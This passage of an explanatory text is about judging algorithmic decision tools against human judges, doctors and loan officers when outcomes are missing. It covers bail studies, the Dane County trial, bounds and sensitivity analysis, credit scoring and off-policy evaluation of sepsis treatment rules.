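Two further calculations suggest that this problem is limited. First, most of the algorithm's gain came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and the outcomes for that group are on record. Second, the researchers assumed the worst about the others, that everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court if released. The algorithm still kept 58.3% of its reduction in missed court dates and 44.2% of its reduction in detention, which means about 14% fewer missed dates or nearly a fifth fewer people in jail. These figures are more defensible for a reader who distrusts the imputation.

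Kleinberg and colleagues repeated the simulation on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large US counties, this time predicting missed court dates or re-arrest. The algorithm could cut these failures by 18.8% or detention by 24.5%. The national data do not identify the judges, so the researchers couldn't use contraction, and this result depends much more on the filled-in outcomes.

### Other aims, race and how judges respond

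A judge who seems to rank defendants badly by their risk of missing court may also be considering their risk of violence, a problem called omitted payoff bias. Kleinberg and colleagues found that if an algorithm kept the judges' release rate but ranked defendants only by their risk of missing court, re-arrests would fall by 11.1%, and re-arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%. An algorithm trained to predict those three crimes could cut re-arrests for them by 57.3% and would still lead to fewer missed court dates than the judges' decisions.

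The researchers did not give the algorithm defendants' race or ethnicity, but other inputs could act as proxies for them. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 88.9% of the people the judges jailed and 90.1% of those the algorithm would jail. When the researchers stopped the algorithm from jailing more Black or more Hispanic defendants than the judges had, it kept almost all of its gain over the judges. They could also lower the minority share of the jail population to the minority share of all defendants, about 82%, and still have fewer missed court dates than the judges.

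Kleinberg and colleagues had no data on defendants' jobs or families, so they turned to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia. Eight of 16 judges received bail guidelines based on predicted risk, and their decisions followed the guidelines much more often than the other judges' did. Kleinberg and colleagues reason that judges who were already balancing all their aims well would have ignored the guidelines. This is weak evidence, since judges may also follow official guidelines out of deference or to avoid blame.

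Money bail causes another difficulty, because some of the released defendants in the data had paid a deposit, which gave them a reason to come back to court. Simulating the release of a jailed defendant requires assuming that the algorithm could set bail that leads to the same behavior as that of the released defendants. Contraction avoids this problem because it only adds detentions.

The largest difference between the simulation and a real court is that every simulated decision follows the algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues expected real judges to use the predictions as advice and said that only a trial could show how judges would respond. Ludwig and Mullainathan, two of Kleinberg's coauthors, later wrote that algorithms in criminal justice had often helped less than people hoped, partly because developers too often neglect how the person making the final decision will react. In the Dane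 County trial, for example, judges made errors as often with the algorithm's advice as without it. The 24.7% figure therefore estimates the gain from the algorithm alone, and a court that uses the algorithm as advice should not expect a gain that large.

### Judges who override an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who already received algorithmic advice. Their report on each case includes two risk scores, a recommendation to release or detain, and details that the algorithm does not use. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

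A judge may override the algorithm because they assess the defendant's risk differently or because they prefer to release more or fewer people. To set the second reason aside, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who releases 85% of defendants, the researchers asked how often the 85% with the lowest risk scores would miss court or be re-arrested. This avoids a difference in release rates, which complicated the Dane County comparison because the algorithm was stricter than the judges.

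The 85% of people the algorithm would release include some whom judges jailed, so some outcomes are missing. The researchers estimated the group's average misconduct rate by extrapolation. For example, among people below a given risk score, judges who release 80% might see misconduct in 12% of those they release, while judges who release 90% see 13%. A straight line through these two points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%. Everyone is released at that rate, so 14% is the estimated misconduct rate for the whole group. Repeating this for a range of score cut-offs gives the algorithm's estimated misconduct rate at each release rate.

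Without using the rota, Angelova and colleagues could only conclude that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. They got this range by assuming first that no jailed defendant would have offended or missed court if released, and then that all of them would have.

By extrapolating across judges, the researchers estimated that 90% of judges do worse than the algorithm. The typical judge's overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The straight-line assumption has limited influence on these estimates because some judges released over 95% of defendants, which left only a short distance to extrapolate. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse. The result was also about the same when they weighted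 each type of misconduct by its cost to society.

Angelova and colleagues also estimated that 69% of judges did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people, although this figure is less certain. Misconduct averaged 15.9% among the people the judges released, compared with an estimated 14.7% for all defendants. The researchers conclude that the court could lower its misconduct rate by releasing everyone. That would lower the rate per released person but increase total misconduct. The judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and about 13 of those 83 missed court or were re-arrested. Releasing all 100 would raise that number to about 15.

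The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. That estimate has a standard error of about 6 points, so the true share could be close to zero or above 20%. Skill does seem to last, though, because judges who did well relative to the algorithm in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, which luck would not produce. The estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify the better ones, so a court could not simply use them to choose which judges may override the algorithm.

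Angelova and colleagues could still compare judges who were likely to be better with judges who were likely to be worse. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often for defendants with similar records. Experience, sex, race, party and legal training did not predict who did better. Only police work did, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

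The difference seems to come from how judges use unrecorded information. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the facts that the algorithm uses. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so whatever else they considered must have helped. The weaker judges did worse than theirs. They gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and set money bail more often. They also became more likely to jail low-risk people after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, while the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

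These results might not carry over to courts where judges learn more in person. Judges here usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to gather information that the algorithm lacked.

The variation in skill is also a problem for contraction, which assumes that lenient and strict judges are equally good at using unrecorded information. Among judges in this city with the same release rate, some had far higher misconduct rates than others, so a researcher who started from one very lenient judge could be badly misled. But the better judges were spread evenly across release rates. If New York is similar, pooling a fifth of its judges, as Kleinberg and colleagues did, makes the assumption much safer, because differences in skill within each group roughly average out.

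### Heart attack tests that doctors did not order

In medicine, the missing outcome is often a test result. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large US hospital. Doctors who suspect a blocked heart artery can order a stress test or a catheterization, in which a cardiologist injects dye into the arteries to look for the blockage. They ordered one of these after 2.9% of visits. The researchers counted a test as positive if the patient then had a stent or open-heart surgery, which happened to 14.6% of the patients tested.

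An algorithm trained on the tested patients predicted who would test positive. Finding unnecessary tests was fairly easy because every tested patient has a result. The average test cost $89,714 for each year of life it saved, below the usual US threshold of $150,000 for good value. But 62% of tests exceeded that threshold, and tests on the lowest-risk fifth of tested patients cost about $1.35 million per year of life saved.

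Finding patients whom doctors should have tested was harder. Doctors tested only 38.3% of the patients in the highest risk group. If the algorithm's predictions for the high-risk untested patients were right, testing them would have found 2,738 blockages, about ten times as many as doctors found in the same sample. Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider this number implausible. For many patients, doctors had seen an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, that the algorithm did not have. When the researchers added ECGs where available, the predicted risk fell for all the highest-risk untested patients. Filling in outcomes from similar patients would therefore have made the doctors look much worse than they were.

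The researchers instead used an outcome that doesn't depend on testing. An untreated blockage often leads to death, a dangerous heart rhythm or a later diagnosis of heart damage, and the hospital could see many of these events even in patients it hadn't tested. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the chance of such an event within 30 days is above 2%. Among untested patients in the highest of ten risk groups, 15.6% had one within 30 days.

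Among high-risk untested patients who did not even get an ECG, 4.3% had one of these events within 30 days, still twice the guideline threshold. The doctors seem not to have suspected a heart problem in these patients. If they had, they would normally have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and painless, even for patients they thought too frail for surgery or a stent.

For more direct evidence, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared patients who arrived at the same hour and on the same day of the week but were seen by different triage shifts. Triage staff see a patient first and can influence whether the doctor orders a test, for instance by mentioning that the patient was sweating. Some shifts test more than others, and which one a patient gets depends partly on chance. The researchers measured how readily a shift tested by its testing rate for all its other patients, so that a patient's own condition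 could not affect the measure.

On average, patients who arrived during high-testing shifts were no healthier afterward than those who arrived during low-testing shifts. But among the fifth of patients at highest risk, the one-year death rate was about 2.5 percentage points lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest, a reduction of roughly a third. Deaths are recorded for everyone, so this comparison does not require the missing test results.

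This approach requires that triage staff affect long-term survival only through testing. That assumption would fail if a careful team ordered more tests and also noticed other dangers. But such care would probably help patients at every level of risk, and the researchers found a benefit only where the algorithm predicted heart trouble. A greater weakness is that even a fairly large difference between shifts changed a patient's chance of a test by only 0.19 percentage points on average, so the estimate depends on small differences in testing across many visits.

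The low-testing shifts tested fewer high-risk patients as well as fewer low-risk ones. The lowest-testing quarter of shifts tested 0.4% of the lowest-risk patients, compared with 3.0% in the highest-testing quarter, and 5.8% of the highest-risk patients, compared with 32.3%. New York's stricter judges had likewise detained people at every level of risk. A hospital that paid its doctors to test less would probably lose many of its most valuable tests along with the useless ones.

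The shift comparison is limited in the same way as contraction, because it provides no information about patients whom even the highest-testing shift would not test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore estimated how many tests the hospital would add if every shift tested high-risk patients as often as the highest-testing shifts did. The number of tests would rise by 15.6% if they counted only patients in the risk group with a proven fall in deaths, and by 99.5% if they also counted everyone for whom a test looked cost-effective.

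## Bounds on the difference when outcomes stay missing

Many lenders and clinics have no rota to use, and even the most lenient judge detains some people, so nobody sees how they would have behaved if released. Researchers who don't want to guess about these cases can calculate bounds, the lowest and highest values of a quantity that fit the data. This is also called partial identification. The bounds on a system's error rate are often very wide, but those on the difference between the system's and the staff's error rates can be much narrower, because many of the unknown outcomes would change both rates by the same amount.

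### The difference in the loan example

In the invented example of 1,000 loan applicants, the officers and the model each approve 600 people, 500 of them the same. Suppose a default and a wrongful refusal count equally, so the loss weight *w* is 1 and the expected loss is the error rate. The officers' errors include everyone they refused who would have repaid. If all 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, the officers made 60 errors, or 6%. If all 400 would have repaid, they made 460, or 46%. The model's error rate is just as uncertain, ranging from 12% to 52%.

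To compare the two, we sort the applicants by who approved them and count the errors in each group. Let *x* be the number of defaults among the 100 people whom only the model would approve, and *z* the number among the 300 whom both sides refuse.

| | Officers' errors | Model's errors | Model minus officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve (500, of whom 40 default) | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Only the officers approve (100, of whom 20 default) | 20 | 80 | +60 |
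| Only the model approves (100) | 100 − *x* | *x* | 2*x* − 100 |
| Both refuse (300) | 300 − *z* | 300 − *z* | 0 |
| All 1,000 | | | 2*x* − 40 |

The 300 people whom both sides refuse don't affect the difference, because the officers and the model are right or wrong about them together. The only remaining unknown is *x*, the number of the 100 newcomers who would default. If none would default, the model makes 40 fewer errors than the officers, and its error rate is 4 percentage points lower. If all of them would, it makes 160 more errors, and its error rate is 16 points higher. The error rates are equal if 20 would default.

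The range from −4 to +16 is 20 points wide, which is twice the 10% of applicants whom only the model would approve. The factor is two because each newcomer who would default instead of repaying adds an error to the model's count and removes one from the officers'. With other loss weights, the default costs 1 and the avoided refusal is worth *w*, so the general formula, which D'Amour derives for a single group of decision-makers, is

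width of the bounds = (1 + *w*) × share of cases that only the system would approve

For the lender whose *w* is 0.1, the difference in expected loss runs from −2.2 to +8.8 points.

The people whom only the officers approve don't widen the bounds, because the lender knows whether they repaid. If a model turned those 100 people away and approved nobody new, the lender could compute the difference exactly. At equal weights the model would be 6 points worse, because it would have refused 80 good customers to avoid 20 defaults. With *w* at 0.1 it would be better, because the 20 defaults would outweigh the 80 lost customers.

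### Showing the advice at random

A trial can remove some of this doubt while people still make every decision. In the design that Ben-Michael and colleagues analyze, the decision-makers see the system's advice only in randomly selected cases. Suppose the lender runs such a trial with 1,000 applicants in each group.

| | Officers alone | Officers with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 540 | 570 |
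| Approved and defaulted | 60 | 50 |
| Refused, outcome unknown | 400 | 380 |

The advice prevented ten defaults, so there are ten fewer false negatives. The false positives are hidden among the refused applicants, and the lender can't count them in either group. But because chance decided who went into which group, both groups contain about the same number of people who would repay. Call that number *R*. The officers alone wrongly refused *R* − 540 people, and the officers with advice wrongly refused *R* − 570. The difference is 30, whatever *R* is. The advice therefore prevented 40 errors per 1,000 applicants and lowered the error rate by 4 points, although both error rates remain unknown. In general,

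change in expected loss = change in share approved who default − *w* × change in share approved who repay

where both shares are fractions of all applicants. D'Amour points out that this asks little of an organization that already runs such trials, because the formula needs only the numbers it already tracks, how many cases it approves and how many of those go wrong.

The result depends on three conditions, none of which concerns how the officers make up their minds:

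- Chance decides which cases come with advice, and every case could have gone either way.
- The advice affects the outcome only by changing the decision. This fails if an officer tells applicants that the model rated them a bad risk and they then behave differently.
- The advice in one case does not affect decisions in others. If officers learn from the advice and apply the lesson to applicants who came without it, the trial will probably understate what the advice does.

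The formula remains valid even if the officers use any amount of unrecorded information or refuse every applicant with a recent bankruptcy, whereas reweighting fails in both situations. Researchers can also apply the formula to past cases without a trial if they assume that, among cases with the same recorded information, nothing related to the outcome influenced who got the advice.

### Using both groups to bound the system alone

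The model did not decide cases for any group in this trial, but the lender can run it on all 2,000 applications and see whom it would have approved. Suppose it would have approved 600 in each group.

| The 600 people the model would approve | Officers alone | Officers with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Officers approved, repaid | 460 | 495 |
| Officers approved, defaulted | 40 | 35 |
| Officers refused | 100 | 70 |
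| Possible defaults if all 600 got loans | 40 to 140 | 35 to 105 |

The two sets of 600 differ only by chance, so the true number of defaults must lie in both ranges, between the first group's lower limit of 40 and the second group's upper limit of 105. At most 65 of the 100 newcomers can therefore be defaulters, and the difference between the model and the officers alone runs from −4 to +9 points instead of −4 to +16.

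The lender can't go further and add together everyone whom either group of officers approved, because no applicant received both treatments. Nobody knows how many of the repayers whom the advised officers approved would also have been approved without advice. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that their bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can justify a narrower range without further assumptions. D'Amour adds that pooling the groups improves on an older practice of using only the most permissive decision-makers. Here those are the advised officers, who on their own would leave 70 uncertain cases instead of 65.

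The bounds can tighten further if researchers calculate them separately for groups of applicants with similar records and then average the results, though smaller groups make each calculation less reliable. Researchers can also calculate bounds for rules other than the system that gave the advice, as long as they can work out what the rule would have decided in each past case.

The range from −4 to +9 exists because some outcomes are missing, so a larger trial would not narrow it. A larger trial would only reduce the margin of error around each end. Reported bounds therefore have two kinds of uncertainty, and a reader needs to know which is larger before asking for more data.

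### The Dane County trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied these results to their trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool scores an arrestee's risks of missing court and of committing a new crime, each on a six-level scale, and flags arrestees at risk of committing a violent crime. A formula then combines the scores with local considerations, such as the county's resources, to recommend cash bail or a signature bond. Some arrestees pay the bail and go free, while others with signature bonds stay in jail because another authority has asked to hold them, so the bail decision alone does not determine who is jailed.

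The analysis covers 1,891 hearings, each with a 50% chance of including the recommendation. The researchers kept only first arrests, to limit the chance that one case influenced another. The counts come from an earlier version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

| | 943 hearings without advice | 948 hearings with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool agree | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
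| Only the tool favors cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Only the judge sets cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |

Disagreement fell from 30.1% to 24.5%, so the judges paid some attention to the advice, but it did not make them measurably more accurate. The changes in false positives, false negatives and total errors were statistically indistinguishable from zero for missed court dates, new crimes and violent crimes, both in the whole sample and for men, women, white and non-white arrestees separately. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider the trial reasonably large for its purpose, and Ben-Michael and colleagues call the estimates relatively precise, so a large benefit would probably have been visible. These are interim data from about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the researchers offer them as an illustration of the method.

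Comparing the tool alone with the judge requires bounds, but bounds can still give an answer, as a rough calculation from the hearings without advice shows. The court knows what happened to the 195 people whom only the tool would have put on cash bail, because the judge gave them signature bonds. Suppose a quarter of them committed a new crime, as in the trial as a whole. Then about 146 of these 195 recommendations would have been false positives. Nobody knows what the 89 people whom only the judge put on cash bail would have done on signature bonds. But even if none of them would have committed a new crime, the judge made only 89 false positives that the tool avoided. Under this assumption, the tool has at least 57 more false positives than the judge, or about 6% of all hearings.

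Using the recorded outcomes and both halves of the trial, the researchers also found that the tool alone produces a substantially larger share of false positives, but they generally found no significant difference in false negatives. For all errors together, the rough calculation gives a range from about 1 to 20 points in the judge's favor, and the lower end is close enough to zero that it could be due to chance. With new crime as the outcome, the researchers found a statistically significant gap in total errors only for some groups, including non-white arrestees.

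Whether the bounds show that the judge or the tool is better therefore depends on the loss weight *w*. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested values from 0.01, where an unnecessary bail order hardly matters, to 100, where a false negative hardly matters. The tool was never clearly better. The judge was clearly better once *w* reached 1.63 for missed court dates, 0.35 for violent crimes and, in the published version of their paper, 1.78 for new crimes of any kind. Below these values, the bounds allow either to be better.

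The researchers summarize this as a preference for the judge when a false positive is about as bad as a false negative or worse. For new crimes, that slightly overstates the result, which is inconclusive for a person who considers the two equally bad (*w* = 1). It is also inconclusive for anyone who thinks a new crime is worse than an unnecessary bail order, which may be most voters. The threshold for violent crime is lower because only 5% of arrestees committed one, so nearly all the tool's extra bail recommendations count as mistakes. Even so, the result is inconclusive for anyone who thinks a violent crime is more than about three times as bad as an unnecessary bail order.

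Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the kinds of cases in which the tool helps. The best rule they found shows the judge the advice only if the arrestee has the violence flag and fairly high scores for both missing court and new crime. It would lower the error rate by 1 point compared with never showing the advice. A similar rule for when the judge should follow the tool improved the worst case by 0.4 points.

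The method can evaluate any rule that researchers can run on past cases, so they repeated the comparison with Llama 3, a language model that had never advised a judge. Their prompt asked it to act as a Dane County judge, weigh the risk of unnecessary jail against the risks of missed court dates and crime, and choose between cash bail and release. The model received the same facts as the tool. Like the tool, it was stricter than the judge and produced substantially more false positives, this time in every subgroup. Llama 3 belongs to an earlier generation than the language models of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. The prompt also gave no loss weight and no information about how often arrestees offend, so the model had to pick its own operating point, and different wording might have made it more lenient.

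### Why New York pointed the other way

The simulation for New York City suggested that an algorithm could prevent about a quarter of missed court dates without jailing more people. The two studies differ in almost every way that could affect the answer.

| | New York | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Machine-learning model trained on the city's own cases | Simple points score from nine factors |
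| Decision | Release or jail | Signature bond or cash bail |
| Main outcome | Missed court dates | New crimes |
| Strictness | Matched to the judges' jailing or failure rate | Fixed by the recommendation formula, stricter than the judge |
| Missing outcomes | Mostly filled in from similar released defendants | Bounded |

The difference in strictness probably explains much of the contrast in false positives, because the New York researchers limited their algorithm to the same number of jail places as the judges. Researchers could use the Dane County records to test the tool with a more lenient cut-off, but the bounds would widen because the share of people whom only the tool would release would increase.

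The tools may also differ in quality. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi caution that results like these may reflect the particular tool tested, so neither study settles how algorithms perform in general.

Assumptions explain some of the rest. The New York estimate of a quarter depends on filled-in outcomes and falls to about 14% under a more pessimistic assumption about jailed defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a 2024 reanalysis of the New York data by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, who assumed less about what the judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing the judges' decisions with an algorithm's was an improvement where those mistakes occurred, but replacing all their decisions was better or worse depending on how the policymaker weighed the consequences.

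### Limiting the influence of unrecorded information

The widest bounds include some very unlikely possibilities. In the loan example, they allow all 100 newcomers to default even though approved people with similar records rarely do. At the opposite extreme, the missing-at-random assumption allows no difference between refused and approved applicants with the same records. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) gives a method that falls between these extremes. The analyst states how different the two groups could be, and the method returns the resulting range. This is a form of sensitivity analysis, which tests how much a conclusion depends on an assumption.

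The calculation starts from an identity for people with the same records:

default rate of everyone = default rate of the approved + share refused × gap between refused and approved

Suppose 300 applicants share a profile, and the officers approved 200 of them, of whom 10% defaulted. If the 100 refused applicants would have defaulted at one to two times that rate, their default rate would be 0 to 10 points higher than the approved applicants' rate, and the rate for the whole group would be between 10% and 13.3%.

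The same limit narrows the range of possible differences between the model and the officers. We assume that all 100 newcomers have records like those of approved borrowers with a 10% default rate, and that applicants the officers refused using private knowledge were at least as risky as approved borrowers with similar records.

| Refused applicants default at most this many times as often as approved ones with the same records | Defaults among the 100 newcomers | Model's error rate minus the officers' |
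|---|---|---|
| 1 (no useful unrecorded information) | 10 | −2 points |
| 1.5 | 10 to 15 | −2 to −1 |
| 2 | 10 to 20 | −2 to 0 |
| 3 | 10 to 30 | −2 to +2 |
| No assumptions at all | 0 to 100 | −4 to +16 |

The model does at least as well as the officers unless the people the officers refused were more than twice as likely to default as approved people with the same records. Analysts call this threshold the breakdown value. A credit analyst who uses parceling picks one multiple and reports the result, while a sensitivity analysis gives the results for every multiple up to a limit, along with the breakdown value.

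Someone still has to judge whether a factor of 2 is plausible. The random sample at the online lender Monedo implied that refused applicants as a group were about twice as likely to go bad as accepted ones. The lender's records explained most of its refusals, so the gap should be smaller between refused and accepted applicants with the same records. That smaller gap would be wider than at Monedo if loan officers interviewed applicants and learned things they didn't record.

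Analysts can sometimes use data to set the limit instead. For example, the lender may see a proxy outcome for every applicant, such as default on a credit card. Analysts then assume that the proxy matches the true outcome as often among refused applicants as among approved ones.

Assigning applicants by rota can also provide bounds. If a lenient officer approves 90 of every 100 people with a certain profile and 9 of them default, then between 9 and 19 of the 100 would default if all were approved. The same range applies to stricter officers' applicants with that profile, because the rota gives every officer a similar mix. Unlike contraction, this calculation doesn't require lenient and strict decision-makers to be equally good at using unrecorded information, but it gives a range instead of a single number.

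### What the limits did to an Australian credit score

Rambachan and colleagues tried the method on 372,346 applications for personal loans at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. The median loan was 10,000 Australian dollars. About a third of the applications led to a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. For the other two thirds, the bank refused the applicant or the applicant turned down the bank's offer.

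The researchers built an ordinary credit score from the loans that went ahead and asked how well it would rank all applicants. If the missing applicants were as likely to default as borrowers with the same records, its AUC would be 0.637. If they could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default, its AUC could be from 0.575 to 0.705. An AUC of 0.575 is not much better than guessing, while 0.705 would be respectable by the standards of the pretrial risk scores that courts use. Even a modest amount of unrecorded information therefore makes it very uncertain how good this score is.

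A more robust finding was that the score's average error was about 24% larger for applicants with below-median incomes than for those with higher incomes. The gap persisted until the analysis allowed applicants with missing outcomes to be 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers. To dismiss the gap, a bank would have to argue that factors missing from its records could make at least that much difference.

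The assumptions also changed who looked creditworthy. A second score allowed for applicants with missing outcomes being up to twice as risky. If the bank lent to the safest third of applicants, the two scores would give different decisions on about 10% of all applications.

All these ranges assume that missing applicants are never safer than similar borrowers, which may not be true in this dataset. The researchers note that people may decline a loan because a competitor made them an offer, and people with better offers may well be safer. Allowing for that would widen the bounds. The study also evaluates only a score, with no human baseline, so it cannot show whether the score would do better than loan officers.

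### Canceling what both sides share

*Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) combines the two ideas to compare a proposed system with the existing process. It puts limits on the influence of unrecorded information and removes the uncertainty common to both the system and the process.

In the loan example, an analyst who bounds each side separately gets 12% to 52% for the model and 6% to 46% for the officers. Subtracting one range from the other suggests that the model could be from 34 points better to 46 points worse. That range is four times as wide as the correct one because it combines cases that can't occur together. For the model to be 34 points better, the 300 people whom both sides refuse would all have to default when the analyst scores the model and all repay when the analyst scores the officers.

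How much narrower the new range is depends on the measure. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the reduction grows with the uncertainty about cases that neither side selects. For some measures, such as the default rate among approved borrowers, there is no reduction, because people whom both sides refuse don't count toward the measure. The narrower range also leaves less room for estimation errors, and in simulations with small samples the older, wider range contained the true value more often.

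To see whether the difference mattered in practice, Guerdan and colleagues used about 48,000 records from the program for high-risk patients in which an algorithm had predicted medical costs. Doctors who saw the algorithm's scores had decided whom to enroll, and the researchers asked whether enrolling patients by score alone would have been better. They did not know which doctor saw which patient, so they could not use differences between doctors. Instead, they assumed a limit on how far a doctor's unrecorded knowledge could shift the odds of enrolling a patient.

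One study looked at the patients each policy would leave out and estimated what share did not belong in the program. With the older method, the range for the difference included zero in every group except patients aged 65 and over, so the comparison was mostly inconclusive. With the shared uncertainty removed, the range excluded zero in every group except white patients under 65. The algorithm alone did worse than doctors who saw its scores. It also had the higher expected loss when leaving out a sick patient was counted as ten times as bad as enrolling a healthy one.

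This is evidence more about the method than about the program. The records were a synthetic version of the real ones, made to protect patients' privacy, and Guerdan and colleagues say their findings do not conclusively assess either policy.

Their method is also limited to new policies that use only the recorded facts. If the new policy is a doctor who reads a new score and also examines the patient, the range tends to become so wide that it excludes nothing. Old records can therefore help evaluate AI that decides alone, but evaluating a person who uses AI as advice requires something like the trial in Dane County.

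### Ranges that include zero

Bounds can be too wide to settle anything, as critics often complain. Guerdan and colleagues concede that bounds tend to be uninformative without further assumptions. A lender that pays for an evaluation and learns that its new model is between 4 points better and 16 points worse has reason to be dissatisfied.

The width of the bounds depends mostly on the share of applicants whom only the new model would approve. At equal loss weights, the range is 2 points wide if that share is 1% and 40 points wide if it is 20%. An evaluator can calculate the width from counts of decisions, before looking up any outcomes. Old records are therefore least able to support a company's claim that its model finds good borrowers whom everyone else rejects.

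A range that includes zero can still be informative. At equal weights, the Dane County bounds did not determine whether the tool would make more errors in total, but they showed that it would impose more unnecessary cash bail. Filling in the missing outcomes can hide a wrong assumption about unrecorded information, even though the single estimate it produces looks more useful.

When the range includes zero, the lender still has to choose who makes the decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest treating the human decision as the default and following the system only where it would do better even in the worst case. In the loan example, this rule keeps the officers, but if the lender already used the model and made it the default, the rule would keep the model. Favoring whatever is already in place makes sense when a bad change is hard to reverse, but less sense when the existing process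 is known to be poor.

They also mention choosing the option with the smaller maximum regret, which is the most an option could lose compared with the better choice. Without assumptions, adopting the model risks 16 points and keeping the officers risks 4, so the lender should keep the officers. If the applicants the officers refused are at most three times as likely to default as similar borrowers, each choice risks 2 points. If they are at most twice as likely, adopting the model risks nothing and keeping the officers risks 2 points.

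## Estimating treatment policies from hospital records

A loan officer usually decides once about each applicant, but a doctor in intensive care may change a patient's drugs every few hours. Each dose affects the patient's condition and therefore the next decision. Several research teams have used hospital records to build automated rules for such treatments and reported that their rules would do better than the doctors who treated the patients in the records.

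Hospital records show the results of doctors' decisions, but nobody has followed the automated rule, so researchers have to estimate how it would have done. Using records made under one policy to estimate the results of another is called off-policy evaluation. A policy is any way of choosing treatments, whether a doctor's habits or an automated rule. Missing outcomes are a bigger problem here than in lending, which has only two possible decisions. If an intensive care doctor chooses among 25 treatments 13 times, there are more than a billion billion possible courses of treatment, and the record shows the result of one.

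### States, actions and rewards

Much of this research concerns sepsis. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening blood vessels. Too little treatment can leave organs short of oxygen, while too much fluid can damage the lungs. Doctors differ widely in the doses they choose.

In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, the best-known automated rule for these doses. They built it with reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program learns which series of actions leads to the highest total reward. Researchers who use this method have to define a state, an action and a reward.

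Komorowski and colleagues split the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital into four-hour steps, each described by 48 variables such as vital signs, laboratory results and past illnesses. They then grouped similar steps into 750 states, each summarizing a patient's condition. The action in each step was one of 25 treatments, which combined five dose levels for fluids with five for vasopressors, including zero. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days later and −100 if the patient had died.

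The researchers used 80% of the admissions to count how often patients moved from each state to every other state after each treatment. From these counts they calculated which treatment in each state had the highest expected reward, assuming the rule would also choose every later treatment. For each state, they left out treatments that doctors had rarely given there.

The expected reward under a policy is its value. With these rewards,

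value = 100 − 200 × share of patients who die

so a policy under which 20% of patients die has a value of 60. The researchers also cut the reward by 1% for each step that passed before the outcome, which makes the actual scores somewhat lower.

This reward gives no credit for anything short of survival, such as keeping a patient's blood pressure at a safe level overnight. Developers can add smaller rewards along the way. OVISS, a recent rule for treating septic shock, subtracts 20 for a death and adds 1 each time the patient's dose of norepinephrine, a vasopressor, goes down, so before any discounting, twenty dose reductions would offset the penalty for a death. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to help clinicians interpret such studies, points out that small repeated rewards can add up and have too much influence on the rule.

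### Reweighting patients whose treatment matched

One way to evaluate a rule is to find the past patients who happened to receive what it recommends and use their outcomes. These patients are not typical, so each one gets a weight:

weight = product, over all the patient's decisions, of (probability that the rule gives this treatment ÷ probability that the doctors give it)

A rule that names a single treatment gives it with probability 1 and any other with probability 0, so a patient's weight is zero if the doctors' choices differed from the rule even once. If their choices matched the rule throughout, the weight is 1 divided by the probability of their doing so. This is the reweighting formula from lending, applied at every decision.

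Matches quickly become rare as the number of decisions grows. Suppose doctors choose the rule's dose 70% of the time. They will match it at all 13 decisions for only about 1% of patients, or ten out of 1,000. These ten may also count very unequally in the estimate. If nine had fairly routine treatment and the tenth had an unusual course that doctors would rarely choose, the tenth may count far more than the others.

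| | Chance that doctors match the rule throughout | Weight | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine patients | 1 in 40 | 40 each | 3 |
| Tenth patient | 1 in 840 | 840 | 0 or 1 |

The weights add up to 1,200, and the tenth patient accounts for 70% of that. The rule's estimated death rate is 10% (120 in 1,200) if this patient lived and 80% (960 in 1,200) if this patient died. The other 990 patients have no effect on the result.

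Researchers measure the problem with the effective sample size, which Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, calculate as

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

In the example it is exactly 2. The doctors' death rate comes from 1,000 patients, and the rule's comes from the equivalent of two.

Developers often let the rule choose another treatment 1% of the time, as Komorowski and colleagues did, so that a mismatch reduces a patient's weight in the calculation instead of removing the patient from it. Patients whose treatment matched the rule's choice still dominate it.

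### Predicting outcomes with a model

The alternative is to fit a model that predicts the outcomes missing from the records. A well-established version, fitted Q-evaluation, works backward from the last decision.

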